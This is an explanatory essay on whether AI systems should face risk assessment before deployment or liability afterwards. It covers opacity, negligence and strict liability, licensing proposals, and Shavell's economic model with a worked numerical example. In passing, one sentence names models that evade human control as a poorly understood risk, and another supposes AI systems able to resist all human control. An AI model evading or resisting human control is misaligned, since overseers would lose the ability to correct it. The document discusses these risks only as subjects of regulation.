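# Assessing the risks of AI systems before deployment: the argument from opacity and the comparison with liability

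## What assessment before deployment is, and what makes AI systems opaque

Risk assessment before deployment means working out, before anyone puts an AI system to use, what harm it could do, how likely and severe that harm is, and what would reduce it. Deployment includes public release and use inside a single organisation, such as when a hospital turns on an alert for patients in danger or an employer starts ranking job applicants with software. The practice also applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

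Many lawyers and policy researchers want governments to rely on such assessments more than on lawsuits. They argue that AI systems are too opaque and complex for courts to handle well once someone has been hurt. They therefore want the developer (whoever builds the system) to analyse the risks before release, together with interested parties such as the organisations that will use the system, the people it will affect, independent experts and regulators. The main alternative is liability, which leaves a company free to release its system but may make it pay for the harm that follows. Comparing the two requires some terms from law and economics, and care with the word "opaque", which people use for several different conditions.

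### Control before and after the harm

Economists and lawyers call control ex ante when it applies before the harm and ex post when it applies afterwards. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives an everyday example of each. A zoning ordinance that keeps a cement works away from a hospital is ex ante control, because the town decides where the dust and noise may go before they affect any patients. Chopping down a tree in one's own yard is better suited to ex post control, because it is cheaper to let the owner know that a neighbour can sue if the tree crushes their roof than to write permits and rules for tree-felling.

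The threat of a lawsuit also works in advance, because people who expect to pay for the damage they cause take more care. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) therefore treats liability and regulation as two means of controlling the same accident risks. Under a safety standard, an authority decides beforehand how much care is enough, whereas under liability a court decides after an accident, and only if someone sues. A company that skips a test required by a safety standard has broken the rule even if nobody gets hurt.

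Many activities face both regulation before harm occurs and liability after it. In the United States, a drug company must test a new medicine before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) will approve it, and patients can still sue if the medicine injures them. Economists mostly discussed the two as substitutes when Kolstad and colleagues pointed out that they were commonly combined.

### The forms of ex ante control

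Risk usually means the probability of harm combined with its severity, and the EU's AI Act uses this definition too. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, think it is too coarse for deciding what to do about a risk. They borrow a finer division from the study of natural disasters, into hazard (the source of the harm), exposure (who or what it could reach) and vulnerability (how badly those in its path would suffer). With a volcano, these are the eruption, the people living nearby and the lack of an evacuation plan. With software that looks for skin cancer, the hazard is a wrong diagnosis, exposure grows with the number of patients screened, and vulnerability falls if a doctor takes a second look. A developer who cannot remove the hazard may still be able to reduce exposure or vulnerability. Even a small fault can matter a great deal in a system that millions of people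 use, because its exposure is high.

Governments can require weaker or stronger forms of such an analysis. In the weakest, the developer examines its own system, decides whether the result is good enough, and need not show anyone the work. A stronger form is a published impact assessment, a documented risk assessment that focuses on the people and rights a system affects. Outsiders can dispute it once it is published, although they still depend on what the developer chose to write down. In an outside audit, someone independent checks the system. The audit's value depends on the auditor's skill and on how much access the developer gives to the system and its data.

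None of these necessarily stops a release, but a conformity assessment can. Under this EU procedure, a product may go on sale only after someone has shown that it meets the legal requirements, and the AI Act extends the procedure to AI systems in its high-risk class. For some products the manufacturer may do the assessment itself, so a conformity assessment can have more legal force than an audit but involve less outside scrutiny. Licensing, the strongest form, makes an activity unlawful until an authority has approved it, as with new medicines.

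### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose a hospital uses software to warn nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software fails to flag one patient, who loses a leg. To win compensation from the hospital or the developer, the patient must ordinarily prove damage and causation. Damage is easy to prove here, but proving causation means showing that an alert would probably have saved the leg. Most claims also require proof of fault or a defect, depending on the liability rule.

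Negligence requires fault. Kolstad and colleagues write that the injurer pays for all of the damage if its precautions fell below the legal standard of care, and for none of it otherwise. A developer that tested the alert as thoroughly as the court thinks reasonable therefore owes nothing, however severe the injury. Courts usually also ask whether a careful person could have foreseen harm of that general kind.

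Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if they took reasonable care. In its purest form, which many legal systems apply to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, the claimant has to prove only causation and damage. Product liability is a milder version. The claimant need not show that the manufacturer was careless, but must show that the product was defective. If the alleged defect is in the design, many American courts ask whether a reasonable, safer design was available, which brings back much of the negligence inquiry. For software, it can even be unclear which rule applies. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, observed that AI might count as a product in one context and a service in another, and that this could decide whether strict liability or negligence governs the claim.

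### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot tell how or why it produces its outputs. In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons for this.

One source of opacity is secrecy. A company may keep its code and data from competitors, or a public body may keep them from people who might game the system. In *Artificial Intelligence and data protection*, a draft report for the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union), Mantelero (2018) gives the example of predictive policing, where disclosure could hinder the agency's work. A legislature or a court can overrule the choice to keep a system secret.

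Another source of opacity is lack of technical skill. Most patients, loan applicants and judges cannot read code, so a published program is about as informative to them as a secret one. An expert can help, but that takes time and money.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and form of learned models, which neither disclosure nor expertise is enough to overcome. In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the system's outputs fit a collection of past examples. The system then uses these weights to make decisions, instead of rules written by programmers.

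Credit scoring shows how an AI system can be opaque. A lender might have a written rule to refuse anyone who missed two payments in the past year. Anyone who reads the rule knows why the lender turned an applicant down. The lender might instead train a small neural network on its old loans, with 3,000 facts about each applicant as inputs. The network multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, setting the total to zero if it is negative. It does this 500 times with different weights, then combines the 500 values into a score, using about 1.5 million weights in all. The program may be only a few dozen lines long, and those lines describe the same arithmetic for every applicant.

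Suppose an applicant scores 0.48 and the cut-off is 0.50. The lender can print every number in the system and still have no reason to give for the refusal, because the complete and accurate account is 1.5 million multiplications, which nobody can hold in mind or argue with. Looking up a single weight does not help much either, because its effect depends on the other inputs. The weight on "months at current address" has no effect through an intermediate value that the other 2,999 inputs have already pushed below zero, so a longer stay might raise one applicant's score and lower another's.

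People can study such a model from outside by changing one input and watching the score. This is informative, but Mantelero warns that it may lead them to misidentify the important inputs. In the example, a change that would have reversed the decision against this applicant might do nothing for the next.

Some AI systems are not opaque in this way. A learned score that adds up ten weighted inputs is easy to read, because a clerk could list the ten contributions on one page. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) sort systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic ones. They separate types when the difference affects public values, such as whether a citizen can contest a decision or an auditor can inspect its logic. They also reviewed recent, highly cited research on AI in government. In 31% of the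 papers, the type of system used to motivate the work differed from the type studied, and in 41% the conclusions were broader than the system studied could support. A paper might, for example, open with the dangers of black-box risk scores and then examine a rule-based benefits calculator. It therefore helps to check which type of system a claim about "opaque AI" concerns.

### Complexity and unpredictability

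Writers on AI law often mention opacity alongside complexity and unpredictability. The three frequently occur together, but each can occur without the others, and they cause different problems in court.

Complexity means many interacting parts, often from different parties. A car has around 30,000 parts, but as Scherer notes, designers, parts makers and ordinary mechanics understand well how they fit together, so a car is complex but not opaque. AI systems also combine components from many parties. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that anyone may propose changes to. By April 2015 it had incorporated more than 18,000 modifications, from contributors who often could not know what products would later include their work. When such a system causes harm, it is hard for a court to decide which of the parties caused it and how to divide the damages.

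A system can also be too complex to understand even when every part of it is readable. Rystrøm and colleagues point to benefit systems in which programmers wrote all the rules by hand, but there are thousands of them, too many for anyone to follow at once. They give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months. The rule is clear, but it may discriminate against women on maternity leave because of how the data record them. Someone who only read the code would probably miss this, because noticing it requires looking at the people the data describe.

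Unpredictability means that people cannot say in advance what a system will do. Chess programs, for example, have a simple goal, and the code of some is public, yet they play moves that go against what human experts teach. Scherer also describes C-Path, a machine-learning program for studying breast cancer, which found that the tissue around a tumour predicted a patient's prognosis better than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to medical opinion at the time. Systems that keep learning after they are sold are even harder to predict, because their behaviour depends partly on data the developer has never seen.

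An opaque system can also be predictable. A network that reads handwritten postcodes may be thoroughly opaque and still make mistakes at a steady, well-known rate that a postal service can plan around.

In a lawsuit, opacity makes it hard to prove a defect or a lack of care, because the claimant cannot show what went wrong inside the system. If the system is unpredictable, the developer may argue that no careful person could have foreseen the particular harm. Both properties also make assessment before deployment harder, since assessors may be unable to inspect an opaque model and may not think to test an unpredictable one for what it later does.

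### Where the argument came from

The choice between ex ante and ex post control is much older than modern AI, as the economic papers from the 1980s show. Scherer, a practising attorney, applied it to AI in a 2016 article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He doubted both approaches, because lawsuits would work poorly for systems whose actions nobody foresaw, and regulators would struggle to oversee development work that needs little visible infrastructure and can be scattered across many countries.

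Scherer proposed combining assessment before deployment with liability. A new agency would certify AI systems as safe, based on the developer's source code and test results and on the agency's own tests. Certification would be voluntary, but someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence to win damages. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would face strict liability, and the victim could collect the full damages from any one of them. Scherer preferred this to giving the agency power to ban products, which he thought would stifle innovation, but he accepted that FDA-style approval might be necessary if AI posed a catastrophic risk.

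Mantelero, a professor of private law in Turin, came to the question from data protection. His draft of June 2018 contains an early statement of the case for assessment first. He argues that where systems are obscure and complex, prior assessment and responsible design are "more efficient" than an analysis that begins after someone discovers a discriminatory result. He is writing about bias in data and algorithms, a narrower subject than AI harm in general, and he supports the claim with a legal scholar's remarks on policing data, which can be visibly wrong without anyone being able to say how. He wanted the assessment to include the groups that a system might affect.

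The finished report appeared in the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence and data protection*, next to guidelines for governments and developers that draw on it. Liability remains in the scheme as "a sort of closing rule", valuable when transparency and the other ex ante remedies have not worked. The published version favours directing all liability to the producer, as in product liability, and suggests monitoring algorithms in use much as health authorities monitor approved medicines for side effects. It does not develop the liability rules further because national legislators normally set tort law.

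## The argument from opacity and the main objections to it

The case for assessing AI systems before deployment rests on several claims, and most of its advocates defend only some of them. Together they make this argument:

1. The people who build opaque systems often fail to foresee how those systems will go wrong.
2. After something has gone wrong, it is hard to trace the cause.
3. Some of the harm is diffuse (a small loss to each of many people), latent (it appears only later) or irreversible.
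4. For these reasons, liability deters too little carelessness and leaves too many victims without compensation.
5. Before deployment, the developer can still change the design, or give the system up, before it hurts anyone.
6. So developers and other interested parties should analyse the risks at that stage, and whoever wants to deploy the system should have to show that it is acceptably safe.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Premise 5 means that a developer who knew about a fault could fix it, but an assessment might not find the fault. The premises also do not establish whether a system should be deployed if its assessment is inconclusive. Requiring the deployer to show that the system is safe is partly a value judgement, because it keeps some safe systems off the market in order to keep out some dangerous ones.

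### Why lawsuits might do too little

Scherer gives a commercial reason for the first premise. Customers want AI partly because it finds solutions that people would miss, so designers have an incentive to build systems that act in surprising ways. A developer may therefore intend its system to be unpredictable without intending any particular surprise. Courts could find this hard to handle, especially if the system keeps learning after its sale. Suppose a warehouse robot picks up a shortcut from one customer's staff and later runs someone over while taking it. The manufacturer could argue that the robot's experience in that warehouse was a superseding cause, a later event that frees an earlier wrongdoer from liability. Scherer warns that if courts agreed, victims might have no way to get compensation.

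Scherer also worries about control. Trading programs can act within nanoseconds, too fast for a person to step in, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 their interaction had a massive economic effect in a very short time. Bad trades can at least be reversed in theory, but damages are a poor remedy for irreversible harm. Scherer thinks governments would have to act beforehand if AI systems ever became able to resist all human control.

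Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, sorts the arguments for risk regulation into four groups. She uses the term for rules that try to measure and reduce risks, usually in advance, while largely accepting them in return for a technology's benefits. One group concerns the obstacles to suing, such as the cost of experts and the difficulty of proving what caused the harm. Another concerns the harm itself, which may be latent, hard to measure, or part of a society-wide trade-off that a suit between two parties cannot settle. A third concerns the advantages of acting early. A regulator who changes a design protects everyone at once and does not have to prove that a past injury was foreseeable. The last group consists of arguments for particular tools, such as impact assessments or an "FDA for algorithms".

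One of her examples shows that the same event can look different in a court case and in a risk assessment. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a video, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. An assessor would have looked at the whole operation, including Uber's decisions to cut the crew of each car from two people to one and to override Volvo's automatic brakes to avoid false alarms. In Volvo's tests, the brakes would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 runs.

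The case supports premise 5, since Uber could have reversed both decisions before that night. It fits the first two premises less well. Five days before the crash, an operations manager had urged executives to bring back the second driver, so someone inside the company foresaw the danger. Federal accident investigators also traced the causes in detail, though they had powers and expertise that an ordinary claimant lacks.

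Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that lawyers exaggerate premise 2. When someone sues a carmaker for negligence, the court looks at the company's policies, its decision to release the car model and the overall fatality rate. It can do the same for a self-driving car without explaining how the car's neural network works, just as it can judge a human driver without explaining how the driver's brain works.

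Ramakrishnan takes more seriously the related problem that a claimant must prove that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If a developer skips a safety test and its model later gives someone dangerous medical advice, the claimant has to show that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), for instance, an appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. If judges treat AI cases the same way, opacity will make suing more expensive and uncertain, but claimants will still have a chance of winning.

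Another weakness of the first premise is that it mostly counts against negligence. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues that negligence does not cover harm that current science cannot predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was omitted. He therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan thinks even negligence can cover such harm, because releasing a system with a large unexplained risk may itself be careless. He cites Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 case in Britain's House of Lords, that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. On either view, unforeseeable failures alone do not justify assessment before deployment. Its advocates also need the harms in premise 3, or some defect that strict liability shares with negligence, such as a bankrupt company's inability to pay.

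Scherer describes several defects in liability that exist whichever liability rule applies. Legal standards for a new technology start to develop only after it has hurt someone, and may take years to settle. Lawyers choose cases for the likely payout, so they may concentrate on self-driving cars even if other systems are more dangerous. But he also thinks juries overestimate unfamiliar hazards, and a trial draws attention to the feature that failed and away from the technology's benefits. Liability could therefore deter too much in some fields and too little in others, but premise 4 covers only the second possibility.

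### Licensing and the burden of proof

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) gives the clearest statement of the last part of the conclusion, that the deployer should have to show acceptable safety. It proposes presuming high-risk AI unlawful until its provider shows otherwise. To get a licence, the provider would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that regulators have far fewer resources than the companies they supervise, that litigation takes years, and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

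They concede that such a scheme may look unworkable because companies of all sizes already use AI. They suggest starting with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, for instance by requiring evidence of fairness and accuracy for systems that affect more than a million people. Licence fees could help pay for the regulator.

They respond to opacity by asking for a justification instead of an explanation. When a network diagnoses disease from lung images, giving the specific reasons for one result may be nearly impossible. The provider can still show that it used relevant data, that the purpose is lawful and that the system does not discriminate. A patient who wants to know why the network flagged her scan would learn little from this, but a regulator might learn enough to decide whether hospitals should use the network.

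Malgieri and Pasquale also point to a difficulty with acting late. In early 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale consider both decisions warranted, but say that many users suffered emotional distress or similar harm. Once people depend on a system, a regulator may harm them whether it bans the system or leaves it in place. Refusing approval before launch avoids this problem because nobody depends on the system yet.

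The point is sound, though the evidence for it is thin and consists of press reports, including one about Replika users upset by changes to the chatbot's erotic role-play. Licensing also avoids the dilemma only when the assessor spots the problem before launch. If a licensed chatbot proves harmful after millions of people have grown attached to it, the regulator faces the same dilemma that Italy did.

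### Liability and the incentive not to look

Ramakrishnan reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the claim that courts cannot understand AI. He defends negligence as the main basis for lawsuits over foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and AI agents, but he worries about how the threat of those lawsuits affects research on risk.

A company that tests its product thoroughly can later cite the tests as proof of care. But the same records may help a claimant show that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the danger, which can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. A purely self-interested company may therefore prefer not to test too thoroughly, or not to record or publish what it finds.

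Makers of toxic chemicals have long faced the same temptation. But regulators can order tests of chemicals and demand reports about dangerous cars and consumer goods. In Ramakrishnan's view, they have no comparable powers over American developers of foundation models. Society also depends unusually heavily on these developers, because a few companies hold so much of the expertise. Many of the leading outside testers used to work at those companies and need their permission to study the models. Some of the gravest risks, such as models that evade human control or help people make biological weapons, are still poorly understood, so discouraging research into them is especially harmful.

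Strict liability would not solve this. Evidence of bad conduct would still tend to increase the award, and evidence that a product can cause harm would damage the company even more, since the claimant would have little else to prove. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that can either keep a model on its own computers and log how customers use it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. If a criminal uses the published version in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to show which model was involved, so the developer has a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Negligence also gives it a reason not to, because a jury may find that choice careless, but strict liability does not.

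Legislatures could adjust the incentives by imposing extra damages on developers that failed to discover or disclose a harm, or that had not employed independent evaluators, and by making directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan thinks these measures are worth considering but doubts they would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives a company some reason to avoid creating evidence against itself. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower independent parties to check that they do so before harm occurs. He would keep lawsuits as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or come under the industry's influence.

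This is a change from September 2024, when Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He thought detailed regulation might be premature because understanding of AI safety was immature and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he thought that understanding was still immature but the capabilities were arriving. In February 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one had reached that point. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking ability. The incentive to avoid looking for risks does not depend on how capable the models are, but it matters more when there are more risks to find.

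Ramakrishnan derives this incentive from legal reasoning and from experience with toxic substances, and does not measure how much testing AI developers have avoided. OpenAI's report on biological risk shows that the threat of lawsuits does not silence developers completely. A duty to assess would not remove the incentive, because claimants could also use a compulsory assessment in court, and a cautious company might fill it with bland statements. The independent checks are therefore essential to his proposal.

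### Whether anyone can assess an opaque system

Opacity seems to hinder assessors as much as courts. If no expert can say why a network rejects a loan applicant, someone who examines it before launch is no better off than a judge who examines it afterwards. Kaminski accepts part of this argument, writing that we can predict that AI systems will fail but not necessarily how, which makes it hard to set standards in advance.

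Defenders of assessment can reply that they can test a system without understanding it. For example, they can count a postcode reader's mistakes without interpreting its weights. But this reply also helps courts. It is essentially Ramakrishnan's point about fatality rates, so anyone who relies on it must give up much of premise 2.

An assessor can run a system thousands of times with varied inputs, often with the developer's help, whereas a court must reconstruct one past event, perhaps involving a version that the developer has since replaced. But the court knows which failure to look for, while the assessor has to look for any failure that might occur, including some that nobody has imagined. Finding out how often assessors succeed requires experiments.

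Licensing and liability also differ in who bears the burden of proof. In a negligence suit, the claimant usually loses if nobody can tell what went wrong, whereas under licensing the developer cannot deploy a system if nobody can tell whether it is safe. Someone who thinks developers should bear the burden of proof therefore has a reason to prefer licensing even if assessors know no more than judges, but this is not evidence that assessment would find faults.

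Scherer adds a practical version of the objection. AI development is discreet (easy to hide) and diffuse (scattered across countries). It may also be discrete, meaning that people design the components separately without coordinating, and opaque, meaning that outsiders may be unable to detect harmful features. A regulator could therefore fail to notice such a project or be unable to assess it.

Even in 2016, Scherer thought the large role of big corporations made effective regulation possible. His worry now applies less to frontier models, which come from a handful of companies that, as Ramakrishnan notes, are spending hundreds of billions of dollars with their cloud-computing partners. It still applies to smaller systems. Malgieri and Pasquale point out that a start-up's software for scoring students could be highly risky despite the company's size, and a regulator could easily overlook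 it.

### Harm that emerges through use

Even a skilled assessor may be unable to find a harm that does not exist until people use the system. Scherer accepts that operating AI in public may be the only way to learn which kinds are harmful. He adds that agencies write rules slowly, so a rule may take effect only after the product has hurt people or become obsolete.

A harm can emerge through use and still be foreseeable to an assessor who considers the operators as well as the software. The Uber crash seems to illustrate the objection, because the danger came from how people behaved. Operators who worked long shifts alone grew bored and looked at their phones. But researchers already knew that people pay less attention to automation that usually works, and Google had changed its testing to allow for this.

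Other harms will be new to everyone, so it makes sense to continue the assessment after launch, for example by starting with a small trial and reviewing the results before each expansion. Malgieri and Pasquale want providers to publish their justification, or a summary of it, partly so that regulators can reconsider the risks periodically. Relying on later assessment weakens the original argument somewhat, because some people will encounter the system before anyone knows whether it is safe. Those people need a way to get compensation if the system turns out to be unsafe, which is one reason Malgieri and Pasquale present licensing as a complement to lawsuits.

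### Agreement on acceptable risk

An authority has to decide how much risk is acceptable before it can approve a system, but a court can compensate an injured patient even if no one agreed beforehand on how many emergencies a hospital alert may miss. This seems to be an advantage of liability, especially where people disagree about what counts as harm.

More testing cannot settle, for example, which standard of fairness the authority should use. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for jobs, and 100 of the men and 50 of the women are qualified. A hiring tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants accepts 50% of the men and 25% of the women. It passes one common test of fairness because it treats equally qualified people alike, but it fails another that requires similar selection rates for both groups.

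Kaminski warns that a risk assessment can hide such choices. For instance, regulators of cancer-causing chemicals once used a factor of 100 to convert results from animals into limits for people. The number looked scientific but reflected a judgement about how cautious to be. She raises a similar concern about the draft EU AI Act, which left much of the technical detail to private standards bodies and so gave them contested policy decisions. Malgieri and Pasquale agree that these bodies would need investment and stronger powers, but would use the bodies until something better exists.

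The advantage of liability is smaller than it first appears, though. In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, which is also a judgement about acceptable risk, only made later, and another jury may decide differently. Only the purest strict liability avoids this judgement, and even then the company decides for itself which risks to impose on others, so long as it can pay for them. Postponing the decision is reasonable when early mistakes are small and instructive, but much less reasonable when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

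### The cost of waiting

Assessment takes time, and people may suffer while they wait for a useful system. Road crashes involving human drivers kill more than 38,000 people a year in the United States, according to Kaminski. If self-driving cars could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year's delay in adopting them would result in about 3,800 more deaths. These victims would be hard to identify, and they could not sue the regulator for asking for more tests.

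Scherer had this kind of loss in mind when he declined to give his proposed agency the power to ban products. Ramakrishnan makes a related point about strict liability. Developers receive only part of the benefit their models bring to society, so if they had to pay for all the harm, they might hold back models that do more good than harm. A licensing authority could also reject such models if the public blamed it for every accident but gave it no credit for the benefits of what it approved.

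The objection is more serious for some systems than for others. Few people suffer if an employer waits six months for software that ranks job applicants, but delaying a better cancer test could be much worse. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest lighter duties for small companies and exemptions for some older systems, although they add that risk does not always increase with a company's size. These measures reduce the harm from delay but cannot eliminate it. The case for accepting delay is strongest when a system could do irreversible harm, because a delayed benefit usually arrives in the end.

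### Problems with treating harm as risk

Kaminski has argued for rules before deployment and still sees good reasons for some risk regulation. But she thinks its supporters, including herself, have paid too little attention to what comes with it.

One problem with risk regulation is that regulators usually assume people will adopt a technology and consider only how to make it safer. An example is NarxCare, software that American doctors and pharmacists use to estimate a patient's risk of opioid abuse. Critics say such software can wrongly flag cancer patients as addicts because they see several specialists. Few people seriously propose abandoning this monitoring, even though one legal scholar found no scientific indication that it reduces overdose deaths. Regulators who looked only for ways to improve the score would not consider whether doctors should use it at all.

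Licensing can address this, because the authority may refuse a use altogether. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research that found signs of Parkinson's disease in the way people moved a computer mouse. They would license healthcare providers to use the method for early diagnosis, and forbid it to companies that wanted to discriminate against the people it identified. Weaker assessments, such as an impact assessment that cannot stop a release, remain open to Kaminski's criticism.

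Kaminski also warns that risk regulation favours harms that people can quantify. Crashes and wrong doses are fairly easy to measure, but a loss of dignity or privacy often is not. Even physical dangers can be left out, as when the American nuclear regulator declined to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. Consulting the people a system affects may reveal neglected harms, but Kaminski notes that it also gives more unpaid work to communities that already bear much of the harm.

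Finally, risk regulation often leaves injured people with nothing, because an assessment that fails to prevent an injury does not compensate the victim. Official approval can even block a claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal regulation of a medical device prevented claims under state tort law. When such claims are blocked, regulators also lose a source of information about what they missed. Scherer's scheme avoids the worst of these problems, because victims of certified systems can still sue, and those who win against bankrupt companies can claim the shortfall from a public fund. The objection is a strong reason to keep liability alongside assessment, but not to rely on liability alone.

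### The premises that need evidence

Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. The first depends on how often developers are surprised by a failure rather than having ignored a warning, as Uber did. Court records can test the second by showing whether claimants lose because they cannot trace the cause or for other reasons, such as cost. Some AI harms are clearly diffuse, latent or irreversible, so premise 3 depends on how large a share of all AI harms they make up.

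Premise 4 is true only if liability deters and compensates less well than assessment would, given the regulators and budgets that governments actually provide. Economic models can identify the conditions under which this is likely, but not how often those conditions hold.

Some developers do act as premise 5 describes. In 2015 an Amazon team noticed that its experimental hiring software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and the company decided not to use it. Other companies might find a similar fault and launch anyway, so it matters how well existing assessment duties have worked. The unstated premise, that assessors can find enough of the important faults, needs evidence most, because the conclusion does not follow without that premise, even if everything else in the argument is true.

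## Economic models of liability and regulation

Premise 4, that liability doesn't deter enough carelessness, may hold in some industries but not others. To find out when it holds, economists model how much a company would spend on safety if it expected to pay for its accidents, and how much it would spend if a regulator set the amount. They compare both with the amount that would be best for society. The models are general enough to cover a hospital alert or a chatbot.

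### Shavell's four determinants

Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation. One is who knows more about the risk. Someone felling a tree in their own yard usually knows better than any authority where it might fall, which favours liability. With food or chemicals, the authority may know more, because judging the danger takes medical or ecological expertise.

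It also matters whether the injurer can pay. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages for the harm it might cause. A hotel company worth $5 million would lose $5 million whether a fire did $5 million of damage or $50 million, so it has no extra financial reason to prevent the larger fire. Big companies can be judgment-proof too, if they run dams or sell a drug that millions of people take.

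The injurer may also never be sued. A man with lung cancer, for example, may be unable to tell whether his workplace, medical X-rays or bad luck caused it. Many latent and diffuse harms never reach a court.

The last consideration, administrative cost, usually favours liability, because courts act only after someone has been hurt, while a regulator has to check everybody. If proper care removes a danger completely, liability costs nothing to run, because nobody has a reason to sue.

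Shavell tentatively suggested that the law already roughly followed this pattern, with ordinary accidents left to the courts and most health and environmental risks regulated. He accepted that interest groups also shape the law.

### The formal model

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, turned the first three considerations into mathematics. A company spends an amount x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h, which differs from company to company. The social aim is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

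x + p(x)h

The total of spending on care and expected harm is lowest when one more dollar spent on care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Companies that could do more harm should therefore take more care.

Under liability, a company weighs the cost of care against the damages it expects to pay. Suppose it has assets y, and victims sue with probability q. It then minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

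where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. Every suit in the model succeeds, whether or not the company was careful, so q is best read as the chance that victims sue and win. If q is 1 and the assets cover the harm, the company's problem is identical to society's, and it takes ideal care without any regulator. Otherwise it acts as if the harm were smaller than it is and takes too little care. It still responds to its own circumstances, because a more dangerous company takes more care until the harm exceeds its assets.

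The regulator cannot observe each company's h and knows only how harm varies across the industry, so it sets one minimum standard for everyone. The best single standard is the level of care that would be ideal for a company with average harm. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. But no company can avoid the standard by being poor or hard to sue, because it must comply before it may operate.

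Governments can also use both, so that a company must meet the standard and pay for any harm it still causes. The threat of damages then leads the more dangerous companies to exceed the standard. Because the standard affects only the other companies, the regulator can set it lower than it would without lawsuits. Shavell proves that this combination works better than either method alone when liability is imperfect but still strong enough to push some companies above the standard. Liability adds nothing to regulation if q or y is very low, and regulation is unnecessary if companies expect to pay for all the harm they do.

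In Shavell's numerical example, harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best uniform standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than this standard if companies have $70,000 in assets and victims sue 65% of the time, but worse if companies have $60,000 and victims sue 50% of the time. Modest changes in companies' assets and the chance of a suit can therefore change which policy works better.

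### A worked example

This example uses hypothetical numbers, with all amounts in millions of dollars. A company that spends x on care has a probability p(x) = 0.1·exp(−x) of an accident, so a company that spends nothing has a 10% chance, and each additional million cuts the chance by about 63%. An accident would cause harm of 20 for half of the companies and 180 for the other half, an average of 100.

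Care is at its ideal level when one more dollar of it prevents one dollar of expected harm. This happens when 0.1·h·exp(−x) = 1, which gives x = ln(0.1h), where ln is the natural logarithm. A low-harm company should spend ln 2 = 0.69, which reduces its chance of an accident to 5% and its expected harm to 1, for a total cost of 1.69. A high-harm company should spend ln 18 = 2.89, which also leaves an expected harm of 1, for a total of 3.89. The average social cost is 2.79, the lowest that any arrangement can achieve.

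The regulator sets one standard for all companies, ln 10 = 2.30, based on the average harm of 100. Every company then has a 1% chance of an accident. Low-harm companies each cost society 2.30 + 0.20 = 2.50, and high-harm companies each cost 2.30 + 1.80 = 4.10, so the average is 3.30.

Suppose liability is weak, with q = 0.3 and y = 50. After an accident, a low-harm company expects to pay 0.3 × 20 = 6. Its first dollar of care would save it only 60 cents in expected damages, so it spends nothing, and the expected harm to society is 10% of 20, or 2. A high-harm company expects to pay 0.3 × 50 = 15, so it spends ln 1.5 = 0.41 on care. This leaves a 6.7% chance of an accident and an expected harm of 12, for a total social cost of 12.41. The average social cost per company is 7.20.

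*Strong liability.* Let q = 0.8, and suppose both companies have ample assets. They expect to pay 16 and 144 after an accident, so they spend ln 1.6 = 0.47 and ln 14.4 = 2.67. An expected harm of 1.25 remains in each case. Spending plus expected harm comes to 1.72 and 3.92, an average of 2.82.

Under strong liability, a standard of 0.69 raises the low-harm companies to their ideal level of care, at a total of 1.69, and does not affect the others. The average falls to 2.81.

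| Arrangement | Care, low-harm company | Care, high-harm company | Average social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.69 | 2.89 | 2.79 |
| One standard for all | 2.30 | 2.30 | 3.30 |
| Liability, q = 0.3, assets of 50 | 0 | 0.41 | 7.20 |
| Liability, q = 0.8, ample assets | 0.47 | 2.67 | 2.82 |
| The same liability and a standard of 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.67 | 2.81 |

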